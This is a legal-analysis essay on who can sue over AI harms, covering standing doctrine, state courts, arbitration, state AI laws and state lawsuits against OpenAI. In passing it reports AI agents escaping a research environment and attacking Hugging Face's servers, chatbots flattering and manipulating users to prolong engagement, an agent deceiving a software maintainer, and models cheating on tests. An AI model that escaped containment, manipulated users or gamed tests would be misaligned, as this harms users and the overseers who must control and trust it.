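Illinois is more generous than many states about who can sue, but its supreme court still sets limits. In *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), a customer sued in an Illinois court because a Walgreens receipt showed more digits of her card number than federal law allows. Federal judges now turn these receipt cases away, so she was relying on the state-court alternative Thomas described. The Illinois Supreme Court held that she lacked standing there too, because the federal law, unlike the Illinois biometric law, did not spell out who had the right to sue. The ordinary Illinois requirement of a concrete injury therefore applied.

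North Carolina goes further than Illinois. In 2012 a political action committee ran a television advertisement against Dan Forest, a candidate for lieutenant governor, without the disclosure that state law then required. Forest won the election, which made it hard to say how the advertisement had harmed him, but his campaign sued for the damages the statute provided. The state's supreme court allowed the suit in 2021, holding that North Carolina's constitution does not require an injury in fact when the legislature has created a right to sue.

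This could help the voter whose AI assistant was secretly working for a landlords' association. Forest's complaint was also about political persuasion that hid something about its sponsor. A North Carolina statute could give each targeted voter a personal right to know who had paid for the persuasion, and a state judge would not have to ask whether the voter's change of mind resembled the harm in an old tort. The company could still raise the First Amendment, which also binds state courts.

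In California, whether someone can sue without a concrete injury depends partly on which appeals court hears the case. Ernesto Limon sued the shop chain Circle K over a defective background-check form he had signed when applying for a job. His federal case failed because he had no concrete injury, so he sued again in state court. In 2022, a state appeals court held that California also required a concrete injury. In 2025, a different California appeals court declined to follow that reasoning in *Chai v. Velocity Investments* and let a debtor sue for a fixed sum without a concrete injury.

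Other states have borrowed the federal test. Texas's supreme court requires a concrete injury and often looks to federal decisions to define it. Michigan adopted *Lujan*'s three-part test in 2001 and abandoned it in 2010. Hua cites Ohio, which generally follows the federal approach but makes an exception for some public rights.

A federal right that only state courts will enforce may therefore be enforceable in North Carolina but not in Texas. Hua also warns that interpretations of the right could diverge, because state judges have to follow the US Supreme Court on federal law but not the lower federal courts. The Supreme Court could correct state courts, but mostly in cases that the company loses. A company that loses can ask for review because the judgment against it is an injury, but a plaintiff who loses and never had a concrete injury can't.

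### The defendant who argued for the plaintiff's injury

A plaintiff who prefers state court may not be able to stay there, because a defendant can move, or "remove", a case to federal court if the plaintiff could have filed it there. Since 2005, defendants have been able to remove most state-law class actions that involve at least 100 people, more than $5 million and at least one class member from a different state than a defendant.

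In *O'Leary v. TrustedID*, the case about the website that asked for six digits of people's Social Security numbers, Brady O'Leary sued in a South Carolina state court, and TrustedID moved the case to federal court. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *O'Leary v. TrustedID, Inc*, O'Leary then asked the federal judge to check whether the court had jurisdiction after *TransUnion*, while taking "no position" on whether he had suffered an injury. TrustedID called this "puzzling" and argued that he had been injured, because the conduct he described was an intrusion upon seclusion.

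The two sides had effectively swapped roles. Whoever wants a federal court to hear a case must show that the court has jurisdiction, so a company that removes a case to federal court has to show that its own conduct injured the person suing it. TrustedID succeeded at first. The trial judge found an injury, which kept the case in federal court, and then dismissed O'Leary's claims for other reasons.

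The Fourth Circuit undid TrustedID's victory on the merits in 2023. It found no concrete injury, because O'Leary had chosen to type in the six digits and could not explain how giving six had put him in more danger than giving five. It ordered the trial judge to send the case back to state court. Public Citizen's *Lack of Article III standing resuscitates state-law identity theft protection claim* describes the effect in its title. Inside Class Actions' *Fourth Circuit Remands Class Action to State Court* (2023), written by defence lawyers, calls standing "a two-edged sword".

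TrustedID may not have broken the South Carolina law, although Hua treats the case as a clear breach that went unremedied in federal court. The trial judge had ruled that O'Leary's complaint did not state a claim under the statute, and the Fourth Circuit vacated that ruling without offering a view. It said only that O'Leary could presumably pursue the claim in state court. No reported state court decision appears to have settled whether TrustedID broke the law.

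Companies have tried to use the federal injury requirement to end cases filed in state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), two people who had parked at an airport in Ohio sued the car park's operator in an Illinois court over the card details on their receipts. The company removed the case to federal court and then asked the judge to dismiss it because the plaintiffs had no injury. The Seventh Circuit refused to allow this. When a federal court finds that it lacks jurisdiction over a removed case, a federal statute requires it to send the case back to state court, where the plaintiffs can still pursue their claim.

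Some plaintiffs now write their complaints to keep their cases in state court. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), Illinois residents sued a company that had built a facial-recognition system from billions of photographs copied from the internet. They sued only under the part of the state's biometric law that forbids companies to profit from people's face scans, and they defined their class as people who had suffered no injury except the violation itself. Clearview removed the case to federal court and argued that the plaintiffs must have been injured. The Seventh Circuit sent it back to state court, noting that plaintiffs may choose to bring a narrower claim.

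This strategy can limit what a person with a real grievance recovers. If the lonely man describes his sleepless nights and dwindling friendships, a jury may award him more, but the company can use the same description to keep him in federal court. If he leaves them out, his case is more likely to stay in state court, but he will probably get only the fixed damages.

A defendant can usually move a state-law case to federal court only if the parties come from different states, so a Californian who sues a San Francisco developer under California law can normally stay in state court whatever injuries he describes. Because so many AI companies have their headquarters in California, its courts and statutes matter more for these claims than any other state's.

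### Terms of service

If the lonely man accepted the company's terms of use, they may keep his claim out of both courts. Many consumer technology companies require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on a phone it had advertised as free. California law would have let them bring a class action despite their contract, but the Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrode that law. State courts must follow the Act too.

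Arbitrators are not federal judges, so Article III does not limit them. A user whose state offers $1,000 per violation could in principle collect it from an arbitrator even if the harm has no traditional counterpart. But a lawyer has little reason to spend weeks on a single $1,000 claim, so some lawyers file thousands at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, and the filing fees alone came to more than $9 million. Companies have since rewritten their terms so that arbitrators take such claims in batches.

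An arbitration clause generally binds only people who accepted it. The recipient of needless e-mail and the software maintainer whom an AI agent tried to deceive never did. These clauses therefore mainly keep users out of court, although users have better claims for manipulation than strangers do and less trouble tracing their losses. Children are a partial exception because the law often lets them cancel contracts they made as minors. State legislatures can do little to free other users from the clauses. Congress can, and in 2022 it let people who allege sexual assault or harassment ignore them.

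### Overriding state AI laws

Congress could also close the state route by overriding the state laws. A proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years failed in July 2025, when the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

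Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI laws. They count 131 of these state laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. The recent federal proposals they reviewed focus on AI development and leave states free to set rules for the AI systems they buy.

A federal law that barred states from regulating only AI development might still block a user's lawsuit over how a chatbot treated him, depending on the law's wording. Training a chatbot to plead with users is a development decision. If Congress barred states from regulating training, the company would argue that the lawsuit was an attempt to do so through a jury. The user would answer that he was suing over the messages he received, however the company came to produce them.

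States can also scale back their AI laws without pressure from Congress. Colorado replaced its AI statute, one of the broadest in the country, in May 2026.

### Writing for a federal judge

A legislature that wants people to be able to sue in any court can try to write a statute that passes the resemblance test. Hua recommends naming the traditional harm the statute addresses, giving the right to individuals, and making the claim depend on something that happened to the plaintiff. The table gives some idea of whether this works, using Hua's counts of how often plaintiffs established a concrete injury under five statutes after *TransUnion*.

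| Statute | What usually gives rise to a claim | Concrete injury found |
|---|---|---|
| Video Privacy Protection Act | A company discloses what a person watched | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Someone steals or discloses a person's data | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | A person receives an unwanted automated call or text | 33 of 37 (89%) |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | A company collects or keeps biometric data without the required notice, consent or policy | 9 of 17 (53%) |
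| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | A debt collector breaks rules on how it contacts people or handles their debts | 24 of 98 (24%) |

The telephone law is the most encouraging example for anyone drafting a statute on manipulation. Like the debt-collection law, it governs how companies approach people, but its success rate is more than three times as high. A telephone plaintiff can nearly always point to a call that reached her and interrupted her day, which judges readily compare to an intrusion. Many debt-collection plaintiffs complained only that a collector had used an outside vendor, which never reached them.

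California's Consumer Privacy Act allows a claim only after "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure" of the plaintiff's information, so anyone who can bring a claim has already lost control of her data. In *Wynne v. Audi of America* (2022), a federal judge relied on that wording to reject the argument that the plaintiff had alleged only a procedural violation.

The 92 percent success rate is high partly because the legislature left out people who would have lost. A Californian whose data a company handled carelessly but no one has yet stolen has no claim under that part of the Act, so she is not counted in Hua's figures. Similarly, if a manipulation statute required the user to have bought something, nearly all its plaintiffs would have standing, but the voter and the user who was not swayed would have no claim in any court.

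Suppose Congress redrafted the $500-per-plea statute to state that a person who has told a chatbot she wants to stop has a right to be left alone, that messages exploiting what she has confided intrude on her private life, and that she may sue over each such message she receives. A federal judge hearing the lonely man's case would then have a specific message, a recognised tort and a statement by Congress connecting the two.

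He could still lose, because Rakoff's opinion in *Popa* suggests that the messages would have to be at least somewhat offensive, and a label in a statute doesn't make them so. But judges owe Congress respect, and the new wording gives them something to defer to. I think it would matter in close cases, such as eight months of pleas that draw on a man's grief, but very little for a single "Are you sure?"

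Stating a statute's purpose can also hurt plaintiffs. In *Hernandez v. Noom* (2023), a woman sued a weight-loss company under Maryland's wiretap law over software that recorded her clicks and typing. The judge noted that the law's stated aims were to help detect crime and to limit the interception of private communications. The judge distinguished these aims from a right to be let alone and found no traditional analogue. That reading seems strained, since people limit interception to protect privacy.

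In *Floyd v. Insight Global* (2024), an applicant sued under a Washington statute that requires job advertisements to state the pay. The judge concluded from the legislative history that lawmakers wanted to spare people the effort of applying for jobs that paid too little, and held that the applicant had not shown this harm. Lawmakers who describe one narrow harm may exclude everyone who suffered a different one.

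### Two enforcement clauses

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them to take a break at least every three hours. The law doesn't prohibit chatbots from pleading with users. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that restriction.

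The enforcement clause lets a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for a court order, lawyer's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The legislature chose the federal phrase "injury in fact" instead of Illinois's "any person aggrieved".

California's supreme court gave "injury in fact" its federal meaning in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011). Shoppers had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, and they sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which has required an injury in fact since a 2004 ballot measure. A company could argue that SB 243 uses the phrase in the same sense and that legislators writing in 2025 knew about *TransUnion*. On that reading, a user who could not pass the resemblance test in federal court would fail in state court too.

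A user could reasonably reply that the 2004 measure expressly referred to the standing requirements of the US Constitution, while SB 243 does not. The $1,000 minimum also suggests that legislators had in mind people whose losses are small or hard to measure. And the Unfair Competition Law requires lost money or property in addition to an injury in fact, so "injury in fact" alone must cover more than financial loss. It is not settled how California judges will read the phrase in SB 243.

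A chatbot might skip its reminders and talk to a 15-year-old boy until three in the morning. He would probably meet either reading if he could show that a reminder would have made him go to bed, because lost sleep is at least partly a physical effect. If he would have ignored the reminders, or if he stopped talking after three and a half hours and slept well, there would still be a violation but probably no injury.

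The clause also makes it harder for users to stay in state court by alleging no concrete injury, as the Clearview plaintiffs did. A user must allege an injury in fact to have any claim under SB 243, and a company that wants to be in federal court can cite that allegation to show standing. This would most affect users from outside the company's home state.

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups and officials sue developers for harm the systems cause. Congress has not passed it. The bill covers defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, all familiar grounds for product-liability claims. Its definition of harm includes death, physical injury, property damage and financial loss, which raise no difficulty under Article III.

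The definition also includes emotional distress and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. "Highly offensive" is the standard for intrusion upon seclusion, so the drafters have done much of what Hua recommends. The lonely man would have a decent claim if the chatbot's pleas had changed how he spent his evenings. The buyer of the air purifier would base her claim on her $180. The voter would have to argue that a hidden sponsor distorted his behaviour in a highly offensive way, and even then a federal judge might say that Congress had described a new injury in old words. The unmoved user would have no claim, because nothing distorted his behaviour.

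Neither clause covers the town that has stopped trusting its school's notices. Both require the person suing to have been harmed, which is why they are likely to survive in federal court.

### Wildfires in Boulder

The best current test of state courts as a place to sue over diffuse harm is a climate case. In April 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Suncor companies in state court. They allege that the companies sold fossil fuels while concealing how dangerous climate change would be, and they want help with the cost of fires, floods and heat waves. According to Legal Planet, their claims include nuisance, trespass and deception under Colorado's consumer-protection law. Almost everyone on Earth has contributed to the harm and suffers from it, so the case raises several of the difficulties that a suit over misaligned AI would.

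Boulder spent nearly five years resisting the companies' attempt to move the case to federal court, according to Boulder County's *Colorado Supreme Court Hears Latest Arguments in Climate Accountability Case*. The federal courts sent it back to state court, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023, according to Colorado Politics (2025). The trial judge then let many of the claims proceed, noting that the companies' argument would leave the plaintiffs "without legal recourse". In May 2025 Colorado's supreme court agreed, by five votes to two, that federal law did not block the suit. The case has not gone to trial, more than eight years after Boulder filed it.

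The companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard the case on October 5, 2026. They argue that both the Clean Air Act and the structure of the Constitution prevent a state from awarding damages for the effects of worldwide emissions. The justices added the question of whether the Court has "statutory and Article III jurisdiction" to hear the appeal (*Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, 2026).

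According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority*, Boulder had pointed out that it could not have brought the case in federal court. Legal Planet says the Supreme Court can review the Colorado decision only if Boulder would have had federal standing, which may be hard to show because its losses are difficult to trace to two companies. That overlooks the alternative the Court accepted in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). Taxpayers and teachers without federal standing had won a case in Arizona's courts about mineral leases, and the Court let the mining companies appeal because the judgment against them was itself an injury.

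ExxonMobil and Suncor have lost an early attempt to end the case, but they have not lost a judgment. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that their lawyer conceded the only harm to them so far is the money they spend on lawyers. If the Supreme Court accepts that harm as enough, companies could ask it to stop novel state claims before any trial. If it doesn't, an AI company facing such a claim would usually have to fight it through the state courts first.

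Observers gave different accounts of how the argument went. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) described a majority as doubting Boulder's case, and quoted Kavanaugh's view that earlier decisions make it "crystal clear" that pollution across state lines is a federal matter. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. A law professor told Drugmand that the companies' broadest theory, based on the Constitution's structure, "had a bad day". These accounts are compatible, because a justice can reject the broad theory and still think the Clean Air Act blocks the suit.

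A ruling based on the Clean Air Act would have little effect on claims about chatbots, because Congress has passed no comparable statute for them, but a ruling based on the Constitution's structure could reach much further. Legal Planet warns that a constitutional ruling might become a template for keeping other "diffuse, transboundary harms" out of state courts. A California AI developer whose system annoys or misleads people in every state would argue that no single state's jury should set the rules for the others.

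According to Roll Call, Roberts himself raised the objection that states have long heard suits against someone who throws a rock over the border and hits a person on the other side. He also worried that if Boulder won, a municipality in every state would copy its complaint the next day. Kagan asked whether the companies' argument would have blocked the lawsuits over tobacco and opioids. The companies' lawyer replied that those cases involved more specific harm and no air or water pollution.

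On that distinction, a family suing over a chatbot's part in a child's death looks like a tobacco plaintiff, while a town suing over the decline of shared knowledge looks more like Boulder. Boulder's lawyer tried to move his clients closer to the safer group by arguing that the case concerned deception, not emissions. Legal Planet expects the deception claims to survive a narrow ruling for the companies. A plaintiff alleging diffuse harm from AI might do well to focus on deception early too, and sue over what a developer told Colorado's residents about its system rather than over the system's wider effects.

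Boulder also has repair bills of its own, an advantage that most private plaintiffs would lack. A ruling for Boulder would show that state courts may hear a case about a harm shared by billions of people when the plaintiff has lost money. Each state would still decide whether to hear cases from residents who have not. The Court will probably rule by June 2027. Alito is not taking part, and a four–four tie would leave the Colorado decision in place.

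## Enforcement by attorneys general, agencies and whistleblowers

Boulder sued to recover its own costs, but a state can sue to enforce its own laws without having suffered a loss. If a company deceives Floridians, Florida's attorney general can sue it in a Florida court under a Florida statute, much as a prosecutor can charge a burglar without being the victim. Federal judges also let the US government enforce federal law without showing a loss. As the Supreme Court explained in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), breaking a government's laws injures its sovereignty.

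Defenders of *TransUnion* argue that if officials can sue over harms that no individual can bring to federal court, the resemblance test does not leave those harms entirely unaddressed. That argument holds only if officials have laws that cover manipulation, epistemic degradation and diffuse misalignment harm, and choose to use them.

### 787 jobs picking apples

A state that sues in federal court on behalf of its residents has to show more. The leading case is *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), in which Puerto Rico accused Virginia apple growers of turning away Puerto Rican workers in favour of foreign ones. The Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue, although the case involved only 787 temporary jobs and the island had about three million people.

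The Court said that a state must have an interest apart from those of the particular people who were hurt. An interest in the general health and economic well-being of its residents is enough. The harm must also affect a substantial part of the population, though judges can count indirect effects. The Court suggested judging whether a harm qualifies by asking whether the state would probably try to address it by passing a law.

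A state has trouble in federal court if too few people share the harm, which is nearly the reverse of the problem that private plaintiffs face. A resident who has stopped trusting her school's notices, for example, has trouble suing there because everyone in town shares her complaint. Under *Snapp*, courts also give weight to what legislatures care about, which *TransUnion* largely rules out for individuals. But the state must still identify a law that the company broke and trace the harm to that company.

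States suing AI companies have mostly avoided these questions by filing in their own courts. A company usually can't move such a case to federal court just because it is based elsewhere, since a state is not a citizen of any state.

### Ten claims against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten state-law claims against OpenAI, nine of which also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders to stop the practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the Act.

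The most serious allegations in Florida's civil suit against OpenAI link ChatGPT to several suicides and to a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which is also under criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Other allegations concern lost money, children's data and addiction.

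In a separate section on manipulation, Florida alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT agree with users in order "to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", which produce training data and sell subscriptions. The state cites a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". One man with no training in mathematics came to believe he was close to a historic discovery, and paid for an upgrade after ChatGPT told him he needed it to continue.

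Some of the allegations also come close to epistemic degradation. Florida cites a finding that AI chatbots made errors in about 45 percent of their answers about world events, and several studies that it says show a decline in critical thinking. The evidence for a lasting decline is thin. In the best known of these studies, 83 percent of those who wrote essays with ChatGPT could not recall a passage they had just written, but the study had only 54 participants. Another relied on office workers' own reports of how hard they had thought.

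None of Florida's claims rests on manipulation or cognitive decline alone, so a judge could rule for the state without deciding whether either is enough. But the practices Florida calls unfair include a product that pretends to have human emotions "to earn the trust and further engagement of its users." That describes the lonely man's companion chatbot well, and Florida would not have to name a user who lost money to it.

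It might still have to prove that users suffered a substantial injury. The complaint quotes one Florida decision under which a practice can be unfair because it is unethical or oppressive, and another under which unfairness depends on whether the injury was substantial, whether it was avoidable and whether benefits outweighed it. Florida's Act also directs judges to give great weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, interprets similar federal language. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but that emotional and other subjective harms ordinarily don't make a practice unfair.

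That reading helps more with diffuse misalignment harm than with manipulation. Suppose the e-mail assistant wastes a minute a day for each of a million people, and their time is worth $20 an hour. Each person loses about $122 a year, which few would sue over, but an official could show a judge the total of $122 million. It is harder to put a dollar value on the lonely man's lost evenings.

A public nuisance claim would suit the example of the town with the invented articles, because Florida defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". The state could sue without having suffered the special injury required of a private plaintiff. Florida would still have to persuade a judge that nuisance law covers a lawful product, which Oklahoma failed to do in its opioid case. The First Amendment would also protect many of the articles.

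The case has moved slowly. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month Florida asked the state court for an emergency order, citing incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked other organisations' servers, according to Sutton (2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The order would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Four nonprofits later asked a California court for a similar order. Florida has a much better claim than they do to be the right plaintiff, but it still has to show that consumer-protection or nuisance law lets a judge supervise AI research.

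### Eight suits in one day

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They coordinated and used the same lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. They rely mostly on consumer-protection law, and Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Most of the harms they describe are physical or could become physical, such as encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice. They also mention bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking. They treat ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to keep them using the product. Iowa makes a separate claim about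 how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

As in Florida, the states plead manipulation alongside injuries that courts readily accept. This makes tactical sense because a jury will care more about a teenager's death than about flattery. Deception claims also let the states rely on OpenAI's advertising, so they don't have to persuade a judge that influence can be wrongful even when every statement is true.

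OpenAI responded that it had built child safety protections into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). Texas has since filed a similar suit, alleging that ChatGPT gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These cases are too recent to have produced rulings on what counts as a harm.

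### A break-in as a public nuisance

California instead sued OpenAI for public nuisance on November 16, as Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, after leaving a research environment that should have contained them. California alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from the models for testing, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

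California is suing for public nuisance and under its Unfair Competition Law, seeking civil penalties and orders to stop the conduct. The four nonprofits had sued under that law in the same court four days earlier. Unlike them, the attorney general can sue under it without having lost money or property.

This suit comes closer than any other state suit to treating misalignment itself as the wrong. The main victim the complaint identifies is a company, which could sue for itself, and California's interest is in the danger to everyone else. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, Attorney General Rob Bonta objected that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A federal court would probably dismiss a damages claim by an ordinary Californian whom the agents never reached.

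The suit still involves a real break-in. If the agents had escaped and done nothing, California would have to argue that creating a danger is a nuisance even when nobody gets hurt. Old cases about gunpowder stored near houses support that argument, though a judge would have to decide how dangerous an escaped agent is.

### Up to a million dollars

California also has a statute for the most advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

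New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The Act gives private people no right to sue.

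A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under SB 53, with $500 million in annual revenue. Penalties can add up if a company breaks several duties, but the publicity may worry it more than the fine.

Neither law deals with manipulation or shared knowledge. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer's loss of control over a model is reportable by itself only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A company might also have to report a model that deceived it in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The two laws named on the front page of California's complaint are much older and broader than SB 53.

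SB 53 does give some private people a role. Employees who work on safety can report a catastrophic danger to officials and sue if the company punishes them for it. An employee who was fired could easily bring that suit in federal court too, because losing a job means losing money. Insiders' reports matter because outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. Florida's complaint relies heavily on former OpenAI employees, including for its claims that the company squeezed months of testing into one week and gave a safety team 1 or 2 percent of its computing power after promising 20 percent. Florida has yet to prove either claim.

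### Reviews by the thousand

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices anywhere in the country without showing that it suffered an injury. Its AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising. In 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which had claimed that the tool it sold for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC said the tool was right about 53 percent of the time on ordinary writing.

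In September 2025 the FTC came closer to addressing manipulation when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from users' attention and how they check for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though the FTC can use what it learns to choose cases.

The agency also brought and later abandoned a case about polluted information. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could turn a few words into a product review containing details the user had never supplied. Some subscribers produced thousands of reviews. In 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to accuse Rytr of giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the review service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the resulting order, saying the complaint had not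 shown a violation and the order burdened AI innovation.

There is a reasonable argument for the FTC's reversal, since someone could use Rytr to draft an honest review and the original complaint did not identify a shopper misled by a particular fake. But it is usually difficult to identify a victim when the harm is to shared knowledge, and an agency that insists on one gives up much of its advantage over private plaintiffs. In 15 months the FTC went from treating large numbers of potential fakes as unlawful to treating the case as a mistake, and no court ruled on either view.

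The FTC's remedies are limited too. A 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. The agency also usually can't seek a fine for a company's first violation of the general ban on deception, unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

### The government's injury, on loan

A legislature that doubts officials will act can let private people sue in the government's name. Under the False Claims Act, a person who brings such a *qui tam* suit files it in secret, and the Justice Department then decides whether to take over the case. The person can keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

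Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer at Vermont's environmental agency, accused the agency of claiming federal money for hours its staff had not worked. He had lost nothing. In *Stevens*, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the prospect of a reward didn't give him standing, any more than a bet on the outcome would have. But he could rely on the government's injury, because the False Claims Act had in effect assigned him part of the government's claim. Stevens lost anyway, because the Act did not let private people sue a state.

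The fraud in *Stevens* had cost the government money. Misalignment and manipulation usually wouldn't, so an AI statute would have to let private plaintiffs sue over the injury to the government's sovereignty alone. A federal appeals court allowed a suit on that basis in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010). Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, had noticed that Brooks Brothers bow ties were marked with the numbers of patents that had expired in the 1950s. A federal law banned false patent markings and let anyone sue and split the penalty with the government. The court held that the violation injured the United States and that Stauffer could sue over that injury.

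Congress could use the same device for covert AI persuasion, for example by setting a $1,000 penalty for each hidden sponsor and letting anyone who proves a violation keep half. The voter whose assistant secretly worked for a landlords' association could then sue in federal court without a common-law analogue, and so could the user who ignored its hints. Both would probably also have a good argument that a contract requiring them to arbitrate their own disputes doesn't cover a claim that belongs to the government.

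The patent law also encouraged opportunistic suits. After another ruling allowed a penalty of up to $500 for every mislabelled article, lawyers began searching shops for products with old patent numbers. Congress ended these suits in 2011 and left the penalty to the government. An AI statute could reduce the risk of similar suits by rewarding only people with inside knowledge, as the False Claims Act partly does, and by letting officials dismiss weak cases.

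Standing may also require official control of the suit. A California law lets workers sue on the state's behalf over breaches of the labour code. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit threw out part of an award of more than $100 million against Walmart because the worker who sued had not himself suffered the violation behind that part. The court thought the law differed too much from a traditional *qui tam* statute to give him standing without an injury of his own, partly because it left the state with little control once a suit had begun.

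All *qui tam* suits face a separate constitutional challenge, which *Stevens* did not resolve. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, dismissed a *qui tam* suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused a health insurer and others of exaggerating how ill their patients were. Mizelle held that someone who enforces federal law for the United States is an officer, and that the Constitution requires the executive branch to appoint officers. The Eleventh Circuit heard the appeal in December 2025.

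Four other appeals courts had already upheld the Act against similar objections, and the history Scalia relied on, including *qui tam* laws passed by the first Congress, counts against Mizelle's view. But her argument has support at the Supreme Court. Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against *qui tam* suits, and Kavanaugh and Barrett said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. If the Court agreed with Mizelle, Congress would lose its most promising way to avoid the limits of *TransUnion*. States could still pass *qui tam* laws, because the rules about federal officers don't apply to state laws.

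### Eleven enforcers and one defendant

One argument for leaving these harms to officials is that most attorneys general can demand a company's documents before they sue, while a user who suspects manipulation can see only her own conversations. In August 2026 Iowa led 15 states in demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Ten weeks later Iowa made its claim over agent testing.

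*TransUnion*'s defenders also value officials' discretion and accountability to voters, but the suits against OpenAI only weakly support this view. At least eleven states have sued, each under its own law and with its own elected or appointed attorney general, so no single enforcer is weighing the consequences for the whole country. Florida's penalties can also multiply as much as damages in a class action. If a judge counted one violation for each of two million users, the maximum would be $20 billion.

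Keller Postman, a private firm that represents plaintiffs, signed Florida's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. States often pay outside firms a share of the recovery. When they do, the firms have much the same financial interest that the defenders object to in private suits, although an official can still overrule the firms.

Politics affects which cases officials bring. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California's suit makes the group less one-sided. All eleven states sued OpenAI, which has the best-known chatbot and the best-known incident. But OpenAI's newest agent cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's December tests, so an official mainly concerned with everyday misalignment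 would probably have started with another company.

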